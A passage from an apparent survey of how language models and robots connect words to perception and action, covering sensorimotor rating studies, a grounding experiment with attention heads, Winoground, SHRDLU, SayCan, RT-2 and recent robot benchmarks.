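Movement is still a weakness in Chlapanis's results, and larger models are not reliably better at it, but this rests on a single question about self-motion. Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, used 695 words that children learn early. One question was how easily a person can physically interact with the thing a word names. On this question, all four models' answers correlated with people's above 0.82, including those of two Llama 3.1 models trained only on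 text. The same models did poorly on actions with the head, but also on how intense an emotion a word provokes, where none reached 0.45. Whether a question involves the body therefore doesn't reliably predict how well these models match people.

People also agree less about movement than about the senses. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, asked people to rate how strongly ambiguous words in sentences involve the senses and actions, because "table" involves touch in "a wooden table" but hardly at all in "a data table". One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. Noise in the human ratings may therefore explain some of the models' low scores on movement, but it can't explain all of Xu's result, which already used agreement between people as the standard. GPT-4 matched people's ratings in context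 reasonably well, so it could take some account of which meaning a word had in a sentence.

### What a good rating shows

A model can learn to give human-like ratings of words' links to the senses and movement without new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of English words. The distances between 1,572 words in the model's ratings then matched those in people's ratings more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.19 to 0.72. A second copy of the model, trained only on sensory ratings of Dutch words, also improved in its movement ratings of English words, from 0.11 to 0.35.

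The model had received only numbers attached to words. Either it already had much of the information and learned from the training how to use the scale, or it learned patterns in how people fill in such surveys. Either way, a high score isn't evidence of perception, and we can't safely conclude from a low score that the model lacked the information.

Asking for free descriptions gives a different result from asking for ratings. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked their models for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had been asked in an earlier study. For "sympathy", the sample answer was "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". They sorted the answers into the senses, inner states, social situations and verbal associations, and checked whether the models used each category for the same nouns as people did. The best model correlated with people at 0.38, while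 two groups of people would correlate at an estimated 0.97. The models mentioned feelings less often than people did and gave more verbal associations. A second experiment included concrete words, and the best score on those words was 0.53.

The 0.97 is a demanding standard because it comes from comparing the averages of whole groups, while ten runs of one model are more like asking one person ten times. The standard for the ratings was similarly demanding, but the models came much closer to it. On the 93 nouns that both tasks shared, they reached 78% of the human figure for ratings and only 32% for free answers. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover information about experience when a question mentions it explicitly, but don't use it the way people do when they answer freely.

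Other recent work also finds that models can have information without using it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that image-and-text models fail to use their visual representations when they work on text. It cites another 2026 study in which language models encoded the layout of an invented map in their internal states but largely failed to use that layout.

### A thing in the scene and its name

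To find out how a model might connect a word with a scene, researchers need to control everything the model learns from. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking with young children. The transcripts include both speech, such as "a book in it", and notes on what is happening, such as "takes book from mother".

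Wu and colleagues gave "book" two unrelated code numbers, one for a book in the notes and one for the spoken word. Normally a model would treat "book" as the same item in both places, but with separate codes it has to learn from the transcripts that the two belong together.

The test uses 100 common nouns, each in ten new contexts. In the match condition, the scene is "The child asked for a new book", and the child then says "I love this ...". The researchers measure how strongly the model expects the spoken word "book". In the mismatch condition, another noun, such as "toy", replaces "book" in the scene, and they measure the model's expectation of "book" again. They express this as surprisal, which is higher the less the model expects a word:

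s(*word*) = −log P(*word*)

The grounding information gain for a word *v* is

G(*v*) = average of [s(*v*) with another noun in the scene − s(*v*) with *v* in the scene]

taken over the ten contexts and the 99 other nouns. Here is an invented example with one context and two other nouns, using natural logarithms:

| Noun in the scene | Probability of the spoken word "book" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
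| book | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| toy | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| box | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average surprisal without a book in the scene is 3.45, so the gain is 3.45 − 1.61 = 1.84. A book in the scene therefore makes the spoken word about 6.3 times as likely (e^1.84 ≈ 6.3). If the model had learned no connection between the two codes, the gain would be about zero.

Wu and colleagues found a clear gain in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer type that reads text in sequence. Early in training, the gain was largest for words whose two codes often appeared close together in the transcripts, as expected if the models had simply learned which codes go together. Later, this relation weakened while the gain kept growing, so how often the codes appear together doesn't explain the gain on its own.

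LSTMs, an older type of network, showed almost no gain. They learned how often the codes occurred together but couldn't use this to predict the spoken word. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because an LSTM compresses everything it has read into a running summary and can't look up a particular earlier word. Mamba-2 also carries a summary forward, so the summary can't be the whole explanation.

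In the transformers, the connection depended on a few attention heads in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues call these aggregate heads because they carry information from the thing in the scene to the point where the model predicts its name. In a 12-layer model, they found an average of between six and seven aggregate heads per test sentence.

To check that these heads mattered, they switched them off. The surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62, so the right word became less than half as likely. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made no difference (4.76). Switching off another kind, which collects information at the scene word earlier in the network, didn't raise the surprisal either. Denning and colleagues had not run a test like this on the BERT head that distinguished agents from patients, so they couldn't tell whether BERT used it.

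Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained on images without text, turned each photograph into lists of numbers, one for each small patch. For the mismatch condition, an image generator painted over the object in question. The gain was smaller than with written scenes, but it grew in the same way, and switching off the aggregate heads again made the right word less likely. They also saw heads with this pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a full-sized image-and-text model from 2023, but did not test systematically whether LLaVA depends on them.

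### Does a described scene count as perception?

The transcripts gave the model no link to anything outside the text. A person had already watched the child, recognized the book and written it down, so the model only had to connect one code with another, as a learner does with a Chinese–English dictionary. Wu and colleagues call the written scenes a proxy for grounding, and accept that this part of the work can be seen as a study of how models connect symbols with other symbols.

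The written scenes still add to ordinary text a record of what was happening as people spoke, which the octopus could never learn from the cable. Similarly, collections of Java code often include tests that pair an input with its expected output. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn from these tests what the code means, but only if its designers had built in the ability to recognize and interpret them.

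The photographs are a better example of learning from perception, because the patches come as numbers that change with the shape and colour of the object, and nobody has sorted them into books and toys. This is close to Harnad's proposal that a system should learn to recognize categories from what its sensors receive. Bender and Koller's argument, which addressed text alone and text with unconnected photographs, doesn't cover photographs paired with their own descriptions. However, the gain was larger when Wu and colleagues replaced the photographs with written captions, so the connection was easiest to learn when a person had already identified what was in the picture.

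Searle's objection that numbers from a camera are only more symbols applies to robots as much as to photographs. A limitation more specific to photographs is that a model trained on them can't turn the book over or find out how heavy it is. In Ostapov's terms, it has part of the perception that level four requires but none of the action.

### Relations in a picture

Recognizing an object in a picture, such as a book, is easier than working out how the objects are related. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested models on the harder task with Winoground, a dataset based on Winograd schemas. Each item has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gets an item completely right only if it chooses the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption.

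| Who or what took the test | Items completely right (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5 |
| Guessing | 16.7 |
| Best model in 2022 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4V in 2023 | 39 |
| GPT-4V in 2023, describing the pictures before deciding | 59 |

The 2022 models could recognize plants and lightbulbs but mostly could not tell which surrounded which, much as a program that averages the words in a sentence cannot tell who saved whom. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, did much better after describing the pictures in words, so part of its difficulty was in using the information it had already extracted from them.

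Plausibility can spoil these tests, as it spoils tests of grammar. If the wrong caption is "the grass is eating the horse", a program can reject it without using the picture. In 2023 Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues showed that, for this reason, programs with no access to the pictures could beat image-and-text models on several popular tests. Winoground is less vulnerable because each of its captions is right for one of its pictures.

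These scores are about three years old or more, and the best models have improved too much since then for GPT-4V's scores to indicate their current level. The Winoground items have also been public since 2022, so a new model's high score could partly reflect memorization.

### Translations that need a picture

"The glasses are broken" translates into French as *Les verres sont cassés* if the glasses are for drinking and *Les lunettes sont cassées* if they are spectacles. A photograph of the glasses would show which translation is correct.

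Early researchers in machine translation with pictures had trouble showing that the pictures made a difference. They trained most programs on captions of photographs, which people can usually translate without seeing the photographs. In 2018 Desmond Elliott gave several programs the wrong pictures, and some translated about as well as before, because the text was usually enough and they had learned to translate without using the pictures.

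CoMMuTE, a test that Matthieu Futeral and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this. It has 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two pictures and two translations, and for each picture the program must assign the higher probability to the right translation. A program that ignores the pictures makes the same choice both times and scores 50%. Their own program scored about 67% for French, so the pictures helped, but not in most of the cases that a text-only program would get wrong.

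Choosing between two finished translations is also easier than writing one. In Pan, Wang and Biemann's test, Qwen3.5-27B had to write the Chinese translations itself, and it resolved every marked ambiguity in fewer than half of the captions.

### Borrowed grounding

On one philosophical reading, language models avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) compares two routes from a question to an answer. A person can interpret what others have written and can also draw on direct experience of the world. A language model turns a prompt into a string of words, which a person then interprets. Those words are useful to readers who have seen lemons and sat on chairs because the people who wrote the training text had done the same. In Floridi's view, the model has no grounding of its own and relies on that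 of the writers and readers.

Floridi and colleagues use this to define hallucination. For a person's situation *h*, let P_human(*h*) be the statements that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(*h*) the statements that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which means that the sources support everything in it. Any statement that falls outside is a hallucination. The definition concerns support and not truth. A model that repeats a mistake found in every reliable source is not hallucinating, while a lucky guess that turns out to be true may be a hallucination. A model with no access to the world can't check either one by looking.

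Models trained only on text do borrow in this way. But their diagram assumes that the model has no direct link to the world, so concluding that it has none adds little. The diagram would need an extra arrow for a model that receives photographs. People borrow too. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Harnad could reply that these people have grounded thousands of other words by touch, hearing and movement, while a text-only model has grounded none.

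Harnad's *Language writ large* holds that large language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. It suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints in human language that become available at a very large scale. This makes it less mysterious that the models can borrow from people's experience, because that experience may have left more of its structure in writing than anyone could have noticed before computers processed so much text.

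*Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree and distinguishes functional, social and causal kinds. On that view, a text-only model might have a good deal of functional grounding, through the roles words play inside it, but very little causal grounding, which requires a causal connection to things. Learning from human authors could count as social grounding, since people also rely on one another for the meaning of many words.

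### Understanding as connection

The other reading starts from what researchers have found inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many ways in which one thing can appear.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
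- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them.

Their main example of the first kind is a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was activated by the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in several languages and photographs. Only this bridge activated it most strongly, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

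Chlapanis and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same kind for sensory and social information. In two small Gemma 3 models, some features correlated with people's ratings at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most kinds of experience. Strengthening a social feature in one model increased the share of social properties the model listed by 14.7 percentage points. But the features also responded to unrelated words, and the effect for the senses was only 5.3 points.

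Beckmann and Queloz accept that a model also memorizes passages and uses shallow shortcuts alongside its better mechanisms, so it could understand one question and answer the next without understanding it. Vladimír Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, goes further and argues that the models duplicate understanding rather than merely simulate it, which reverses Searle's verdict.

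The two readings are compatible up to a point. Floridi could accept the results of every experiment on the bridge feature and reply that the connections came from people's writing and photographs. Beckmann and Queloz could agree about their origin and reply that the connections are now in the model, where they serve many of the functions that concepts serve in people. They disagree about whether the origin of a connection matters once a system has it. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* points out that nobody has settled how much grounding matters to meaning even in people, and proposes looking for differences in behaviour between grounded and ungrounded systems.

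The octopus example suggests one such difference. O couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of objects, and neither can a text-only model, however good its ratings of coconuts are. The bridge feature responds to photographs of the bridge from many angles, so a model like Claude 3 Sonnet can pick out the right photograph from a set. Training on images gives a model this narrow but important ability, which more text would not.

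## Following instructions in a physical scene: SHRDLU and robots

A model choosing between photographs only has to select the right one of a bridge, while a robot told to pick up a coconut has to determine which object is the coconut, where to put its hand and how hard to grip. Emele and Dorna's translation rules could leave open whether the meeting or the colleagues were in Berlin, but a robot has to choose one location before it moves its arm.

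SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, followed typed English commands about a table, a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. The computer drew the scene on a screen, where a simulated hand moved the blocks. There was no camera or real arm. According to *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (Winograd, 1971), SHRDLU had a vocabulary of 200 words. With these, a user could give it orders, ask it questions and tell it new facts.

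### Word meanings as small programs

SHRDLU stored the scene as a list of facts, such as `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)`, where B1 and B2 are particular objects. To find out what a phrase referred to, it turned the phrase into a program that searched this list. The program for "a red cube which supports a pyramid", given in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973), is a short list of goals such as `(GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED))`, where X1 stands for the object that might be the cube.

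The program picks a block to be X1, then checks that the block is red and has equal sides. It picks a pyramid to be X2 and checks that X1 supports X2. If a check fails, the program goes back to its last choice and tries another object. For "which supports every pyramid", it searches for a pyramid that X1 does not support, and the description fits if the search finds none.

Each dictionary entry was a program too, so it could examine the rest of the sentence, the conversation or the scene before choosing a meaning. The entry for "contain" checked what kind of thing the subject was, because a box contains a pyramid that is inside it, while a stack contains a cube that is part of it. "Pick up" meant lift when applied to one block, but "pick up all of your toys" meant put them away in the box. The entry for "one" searched the recent conversation. In "a big red block and a little one", it had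 to identify the second block as little and red, not little, big and red.

LEIBNIZ's verb dictionary could have used its noun classes to handle "contain", but it could not handle "one" because its entries were lists of conditions and could not start a search.

### A command that only the scene makes clear

"Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two parses. Either the pyramid is already on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU dealt with the command in these steps:

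1. The parser takes "the blue pyramid on the block" as a possible description of one object.
2. Because the description begins with "the", SHRDLU immediately searches the scene for an object that fits it.
3. It finds no blue pyramid on a block, so the parser drops this reading and takes "the blue pyramid" on its own.
4. The parser reads "on the block in the box" as the place where the pyramid should go.
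5. SHRDLU moves the pyramid and answers "OK".

If the blue pyramid had been standing on a block, the first reading would have passed the check, and SHRDLU would probably have responded to the same words by putting the pyramid in the box. LUNAR's parser, which used stored preferences that Woods gave it, would have chosen the same reading in every scene.

SHRDLU could similarly use the conversation to work out what a phrase referred to. Early in Winograd's sample dialogue, it does not carry out "grasp the pyramid" because the scene has three pyramids. Soon afterwards the user asks what "the pyramid" is supported by, and SHRDLU answers "the box", because its previous answer had mentioned the blue pyramid. When it could not resolve an ambiguity, it asked the user. For "How many things are on top of green cubes?", it asked whether the user meant things directly on the surface or anywhere above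 it.

### Answering "Why did you do that?"

SHRDLU's actions were programs that called one another. If it had to grasp block B1 while holding B2, it first had to put B2 somewhere, and its list of unfinished goals looked like this:

```
(GRASP B1)
  (GET-RID-OF B2)
    (PUTON B2 TABLE1)
      (PUT B2 (453 201 0))
        (MOVEHAND (553 301 100))
```

The user's command supplies only the first line. SHRDLU works out the others, down to the coordinates of an empty spot on the table. It kept parts of this list after finishing, and used them to explain itself. A "why" question moves up one line, and a "how" question moves down. In the sample dialogue the user asks why SHRDLU picked up a green pyramid, then keeps asking why:

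| What SHRDLU had done | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Picked up the green pyramid | To get rid of it |
| Got rid of it | To clean off the red cube |
| Cleaned off the red cube | To put it on a large green cube |
| Put it on the green cube | To make a stack of it, another red block and the green cube |
| Stacked them up | Because you asked me to |

SHRDLU's explanations of its movements were accurate because they came from the goals that had produced those movements. When a language model is asked for its reasons, it writes a plausible explanation that may have little to do with how it reached its decision.

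SHRDLU could run its programs but could not inspect them. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no example in the scene and answered that it didn't know. When the user then told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and answered "I can't."

SHRDLU could also reason from what the user told it. When the user said they owned every block that wasn't red but nothing that supported a pyramid, it answered that they did not own the box. The box contained a pyramid, and in SHRDLU's world a box supports its contents. Ostapov assigns logical questions like this to level two and above, and SHRDLU could answer this one without a robot.

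### Why SHRDLU stayed with its blocks

SHRDLU's list of facts was complete and correct because the scene existed only as that list. When the user claimed that five blocks had been to the left of the box, SHRDLU replied that there had been only four, and it could not be wrong. A robot with a camera might have missed a block behind a pyramid. SHRDLU therefore belongs below Ostapov's level four, despite its moving hand, because it lacked the connection to real objects that the robot reply to Searle requires.

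Extending the list to other subjects required new facts and word programs for each one. Winograd (1974) wrote in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that translating a newspaper would require building in all the varied knowledge that a person brings to the task. A programmer also could not simply keep adding pieces, because in any realistic system a new piece of knowledge interacts with those already there.

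Winograd also criticized SHRDLU's design because the parser always made the suggestions and the other parts could only accept or reject them. People instead use whatever information helps most. The words "skid, crash, hospital" bring an accident to mind without any grammar, but "Then the other one did the same thing to it" makes sense only after a full parse.

More fundamentally, SHRDLU hardly considered what the speaker was trying to achieve. Suppose someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Most listeners will assume the bottle broke. But if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" means the table, because nobody repairs a Coke bottle. If the request was for furniture polish, the bottle broke, because nobody polishes a broken table. SHRDLU had one small rule about the speaker's purpose, which assumed that people don't ask questions they have just answered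 themselves.

In the same 1974 lectures, Winograd said that he would now do many things in the program very differently. He was harsher in the Charles Babbage Institute's *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), where he recalled working through the famous dialogue line by line. He said SHRDLU would probably have answered other questions close to those in the dialogue, but he had not tried to produce a program that someone else could sit down and use. He compared such demonstrations to Potemkin villages. In *Thinking machines*, another later work, he blames the guiding philosophy of artificial intelligence, which he calls "patchwork rationalism", and likens the intelligence it can produce to a bureaucracy.

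Geologists tested LUNAR, but SHRDLU had no similar trial. Its dialogue therefore shows what it could do with prepared sentences, but not how often it would understand a new user.

### Learning what "to" and "near" mean

Later programmers connected similar systems to real robots but still defined relations such as "to" and "near" by hand. In *Generalized Grounding Graphs*, Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2017) had the program learn these relations from examples. They used a robotic forklift, a wheelchair, a small flying robot and the PR2, a robot with arms. Untrained people wrote the commands in their own words, so a "pallet" in one command might be a "skid" in the next.

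Take "Put the tire pallet on the truck". A parser first divides the command into phrases. The program then looks for a grounding for each phrase, which can be an object, a place, a path or an action. If Λ is the command and M is the robot's model of its surroundings, the program looks for the set of groundings Γ that maximizes

p(Γ | Λ, M)

It doesn't score the command as a single block. Each phrase has its own factor, which measures how well the phrase fits a possible grounding, and the program multiplies the factors together. Here is an invented example that leaves out the verb:

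| Possible groundings | Fit of "the tire pallet" | Fit of "on the truck" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tire pallet ends up on the truck | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The tire pallet ends up beside the truck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A pallet of boxes ends up on the truck | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The training examples pair phrases with the right groundings. The program measures features of each pair, such as the distance between the end of a path and an object, and learns how much weight to give each feature for each word. If the paths that people describe as going "to" the truck end close to it, a short final distance will count in favour of "to". The programmer chooses the features but doesn't specify how close a path must end to count as going "to" something.

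Having a factor for each phrase also lets the robot follow commands it has never received. Once it has learned "near" from examples about trucks, it can apply the word to a doorway. Earlier statistical programs that treated "the pallet beside the truck" as one flat string couldn't separate "beside" from "the truck".

The method still relied on people to supply the groundings for the training examples and on a separate recognizer to label objects as trucks or pallets. Searching through every combination took too long for directions with many steps, so Kollar and colleagues used a simplified version for those. It followed many of the routes to within 10 metres of the destination, which in an office building could be the wrong room. In later work, the group had the robot ask a question when several groundings were almost equally probable. SHRDLU could also ask questions, but it had no probabilities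 to show when one answer was only slightly better than another.

### SayCan: choosing from a list of skills

A few thousand commands won't teach a robot that a sponge is useful for a spilled drink. A language model can supply that fact, but it has no information about what the robot can do. When Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google typed "I spilled my drink, can you help?" into GPT-3, it suggested a vacuum cleaner.

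Their system SayCan, which they described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), gave the language model a fixed list of 551 skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". A robot had already learned to carry out each one. At every step, SayCan multiplied two numbers for each skill:

p(the skill's description is the right next step) × p(the skill will succeed now)

The language model supplied the first number, and the second was an estimate, learned in training, of how likely the robot was to succeed from where it was. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is within reach, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are then 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot goes looking for a sponge. It then adds this step to the text and repeats the process until "done" gets the highest score.

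Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. People judged separately whether it had chosen suitable steps and whether the robot had completed the task.

| Where the robot worked | Suitable plan (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A mock kitchen like the one used in training | 84 | 74 |
| A real office kitchen | 81 | 60 |

Moving SayCan to a real kitchen hardly affected its planning, but many more of its movements failed. About two-thirds of the planning errors came from the language model, and the rest came from the estimates of success. SayCan often stopped too early on long tasks, bringing one object when the user had asked for two. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple.

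SayCan's language model received no pictures. SayCan could act on a request for "the sponge next to the red cup" only if its list of skills included one for that particular sponge, so, unlike SHRDLU, it couldn't use the scene to work out which object a description referred to.

### RT-2: writing movements as numbers

RT-2, which Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an image-and-text model that generated a robot's movements directly instead of choosing from a list of skills. It received a camera picture and an instruction, and wrote its answer as a string of eight numbers. One indicated whether to stop, three gave the change in the hand's position, three gave its rotation, and the last set the gripper. Each movement's range had 256 steps, so the model could choose a movement the same way it chose a word. After each small movement, the robot sent the model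 a new picture. With the largest version of the model, this cycle ran one to three times a second.

RT-2's training data combined recordings of people operating robots with pictures and text from the web. The table compares one version of RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier model that learned mainly from the robot recordings.

| What was new in the test | RT-1 (%) | RT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tasks from the training) | 92 | 91 |
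| Objects, easier cases | 31 | 70 |
| Objects, harder cases | 43 | 62 |
| Backgrounds, easier cases | 71 | 96 |
| Backgrounds, harder cases | 9 | 48 |
| Surroundings, easier cases | 26 | 63 |
| Surroundings, harder cases | 14 | 35 |

RT-2 could also follow an instruction to move a banana to the sum of two plus one, by placing it next to a card with a 3 on it, even though it hadn't learned to add from robot recordings. But Brohan and colleagues found that the robot learned no new movements from the web data. It could pick up an object it had seen only in web pictures, but it couldn't learn how to fold a towel from web text.

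### Misunderstood or fumbled?

Most of the changes in the RT-2 table affect what the robot sees, so they are a weak test of how well it understands words. Testers have to change one thing at a time to separate vision from language understanding.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested models that scored about 95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks. Modest changes to the camera's position or the arm's starting position brought scores below 30%. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models kept making the same grasping movements after the testers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and even when the instruction was gibberish.

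The models could succeed without the words because they had memorized which movements went with which scene. Elliott's translation programs had ignored pictures for much the same reason. A robot test therefore needs at least two instructions for the same scene, such as "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup", so that a robot that ignores the words will fail at least one of them.

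Newer robots usually divide the work between two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model plans the task and a second turns the plan into low-level commands. This roughly combines SayCan's planning with RT-2's method of producing movements. DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists some of the company's results for a humanoid called Apollo, fitted with two different kinds of hand:

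| Task | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92 |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3 |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4 |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7 |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44 |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36 |
| Using a dustpan | 32 |

"Screw in the bulb" is no harder to understand than "unscrew the bulb", and "floor" is no harder than "shelf", so the large gaps in performance between these tasks almost certainly come from seeing, reaching and gripping. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also notes that the robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks.

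Robots can also fail on timing. A robot that understands "pour me a coffee" still has to notice when the cup is full. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model identifies such moments with 91.3% accuracy, and its estimates are off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size is acceptable for many tasks, but an extra second of pouring can overfill a cup.

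### Does acting improve answers to ordinary questions?

Language clearly helps robots act. Brohan and colleagues trained a small version of RT-2 from scratch on robot data alone, and it succeeded in 9% of the tests with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The same model succeeded in 44% when it was trained first on web data and then on a mix of web and robot data. Ostapov's level four and the predictions of Bisk and colleagues about oranges and baseballs depend on the reverse claim, that acting helps with language.

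The best evidence in favour comes from Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a model called PIGLeT in 2021. It first learned how actions change things by trying them on objects in a simulated house, for example by heating a pan with an egg in it. It then learned to connect what it had learned with English sentences. Given a description of a situation and an action, PIGLeT correctly predicted what would happen next more than 80% of the time. It beat a text-only model about 100 times its size by more than 10 percentage points. However, the questions involved the same simulated house and the same kinds of action, so they favoured a model trained there.

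Jiannan Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Meet World Models*, also used a simulated household. They had a program explore it and carry out tasks, then trained language models on written descriptions of what happened. Scores on 18 test tasks rose by an average of 64% relative to the original models. Many of these tasks involved planning household activities or keeping track of objects, which the training had covered. The language models only read about the actions, so similar stories written by a person might have helped just as much.

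A system can also try something out when it is asked a question, as SHRDLU did to find out about stacking pyramids. *Mind's Eye* (2022) turned physics questions into simulations, ran them, and added the results to the language model's prompt. Accuracy rose by 27.9 percentage points without examples in the prompt and by 46.0 with them, though the model learned nothing lasting from the simulations.

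Other results suggest that robot training can damage a model's language. Danny Driess and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on pictures and robot tasks to make PaLM-E (2023). On tests of writing, the smallest version lost 87.3% of the original model's performance, while the largest lost 3.9%. The training mixed pictures with robot data, so the loss can't be attributed to the robot data alone. *ChatVLA* (2025) reports that robot training can overwrite the links a model has learned between pictures and words. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing ordinary pictures and text into the training, but this only preserves abilities the model already had.

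None of this work shows that a model answers questions about a news story or a novel better because it has controlled a robot. A fair test would train two models on the same text and pictures. One would then control a robot and receive the results, while the other would receive recordings of the same actions. Both would then answer questions unrelated to the robot's tasks. Even if acting helps, the gain might be small, because models without a body already answer most such questions well. Questions about movement would be better for detecting a gain, since even the leading models in Chlapanis's tests matched people poorly on them.
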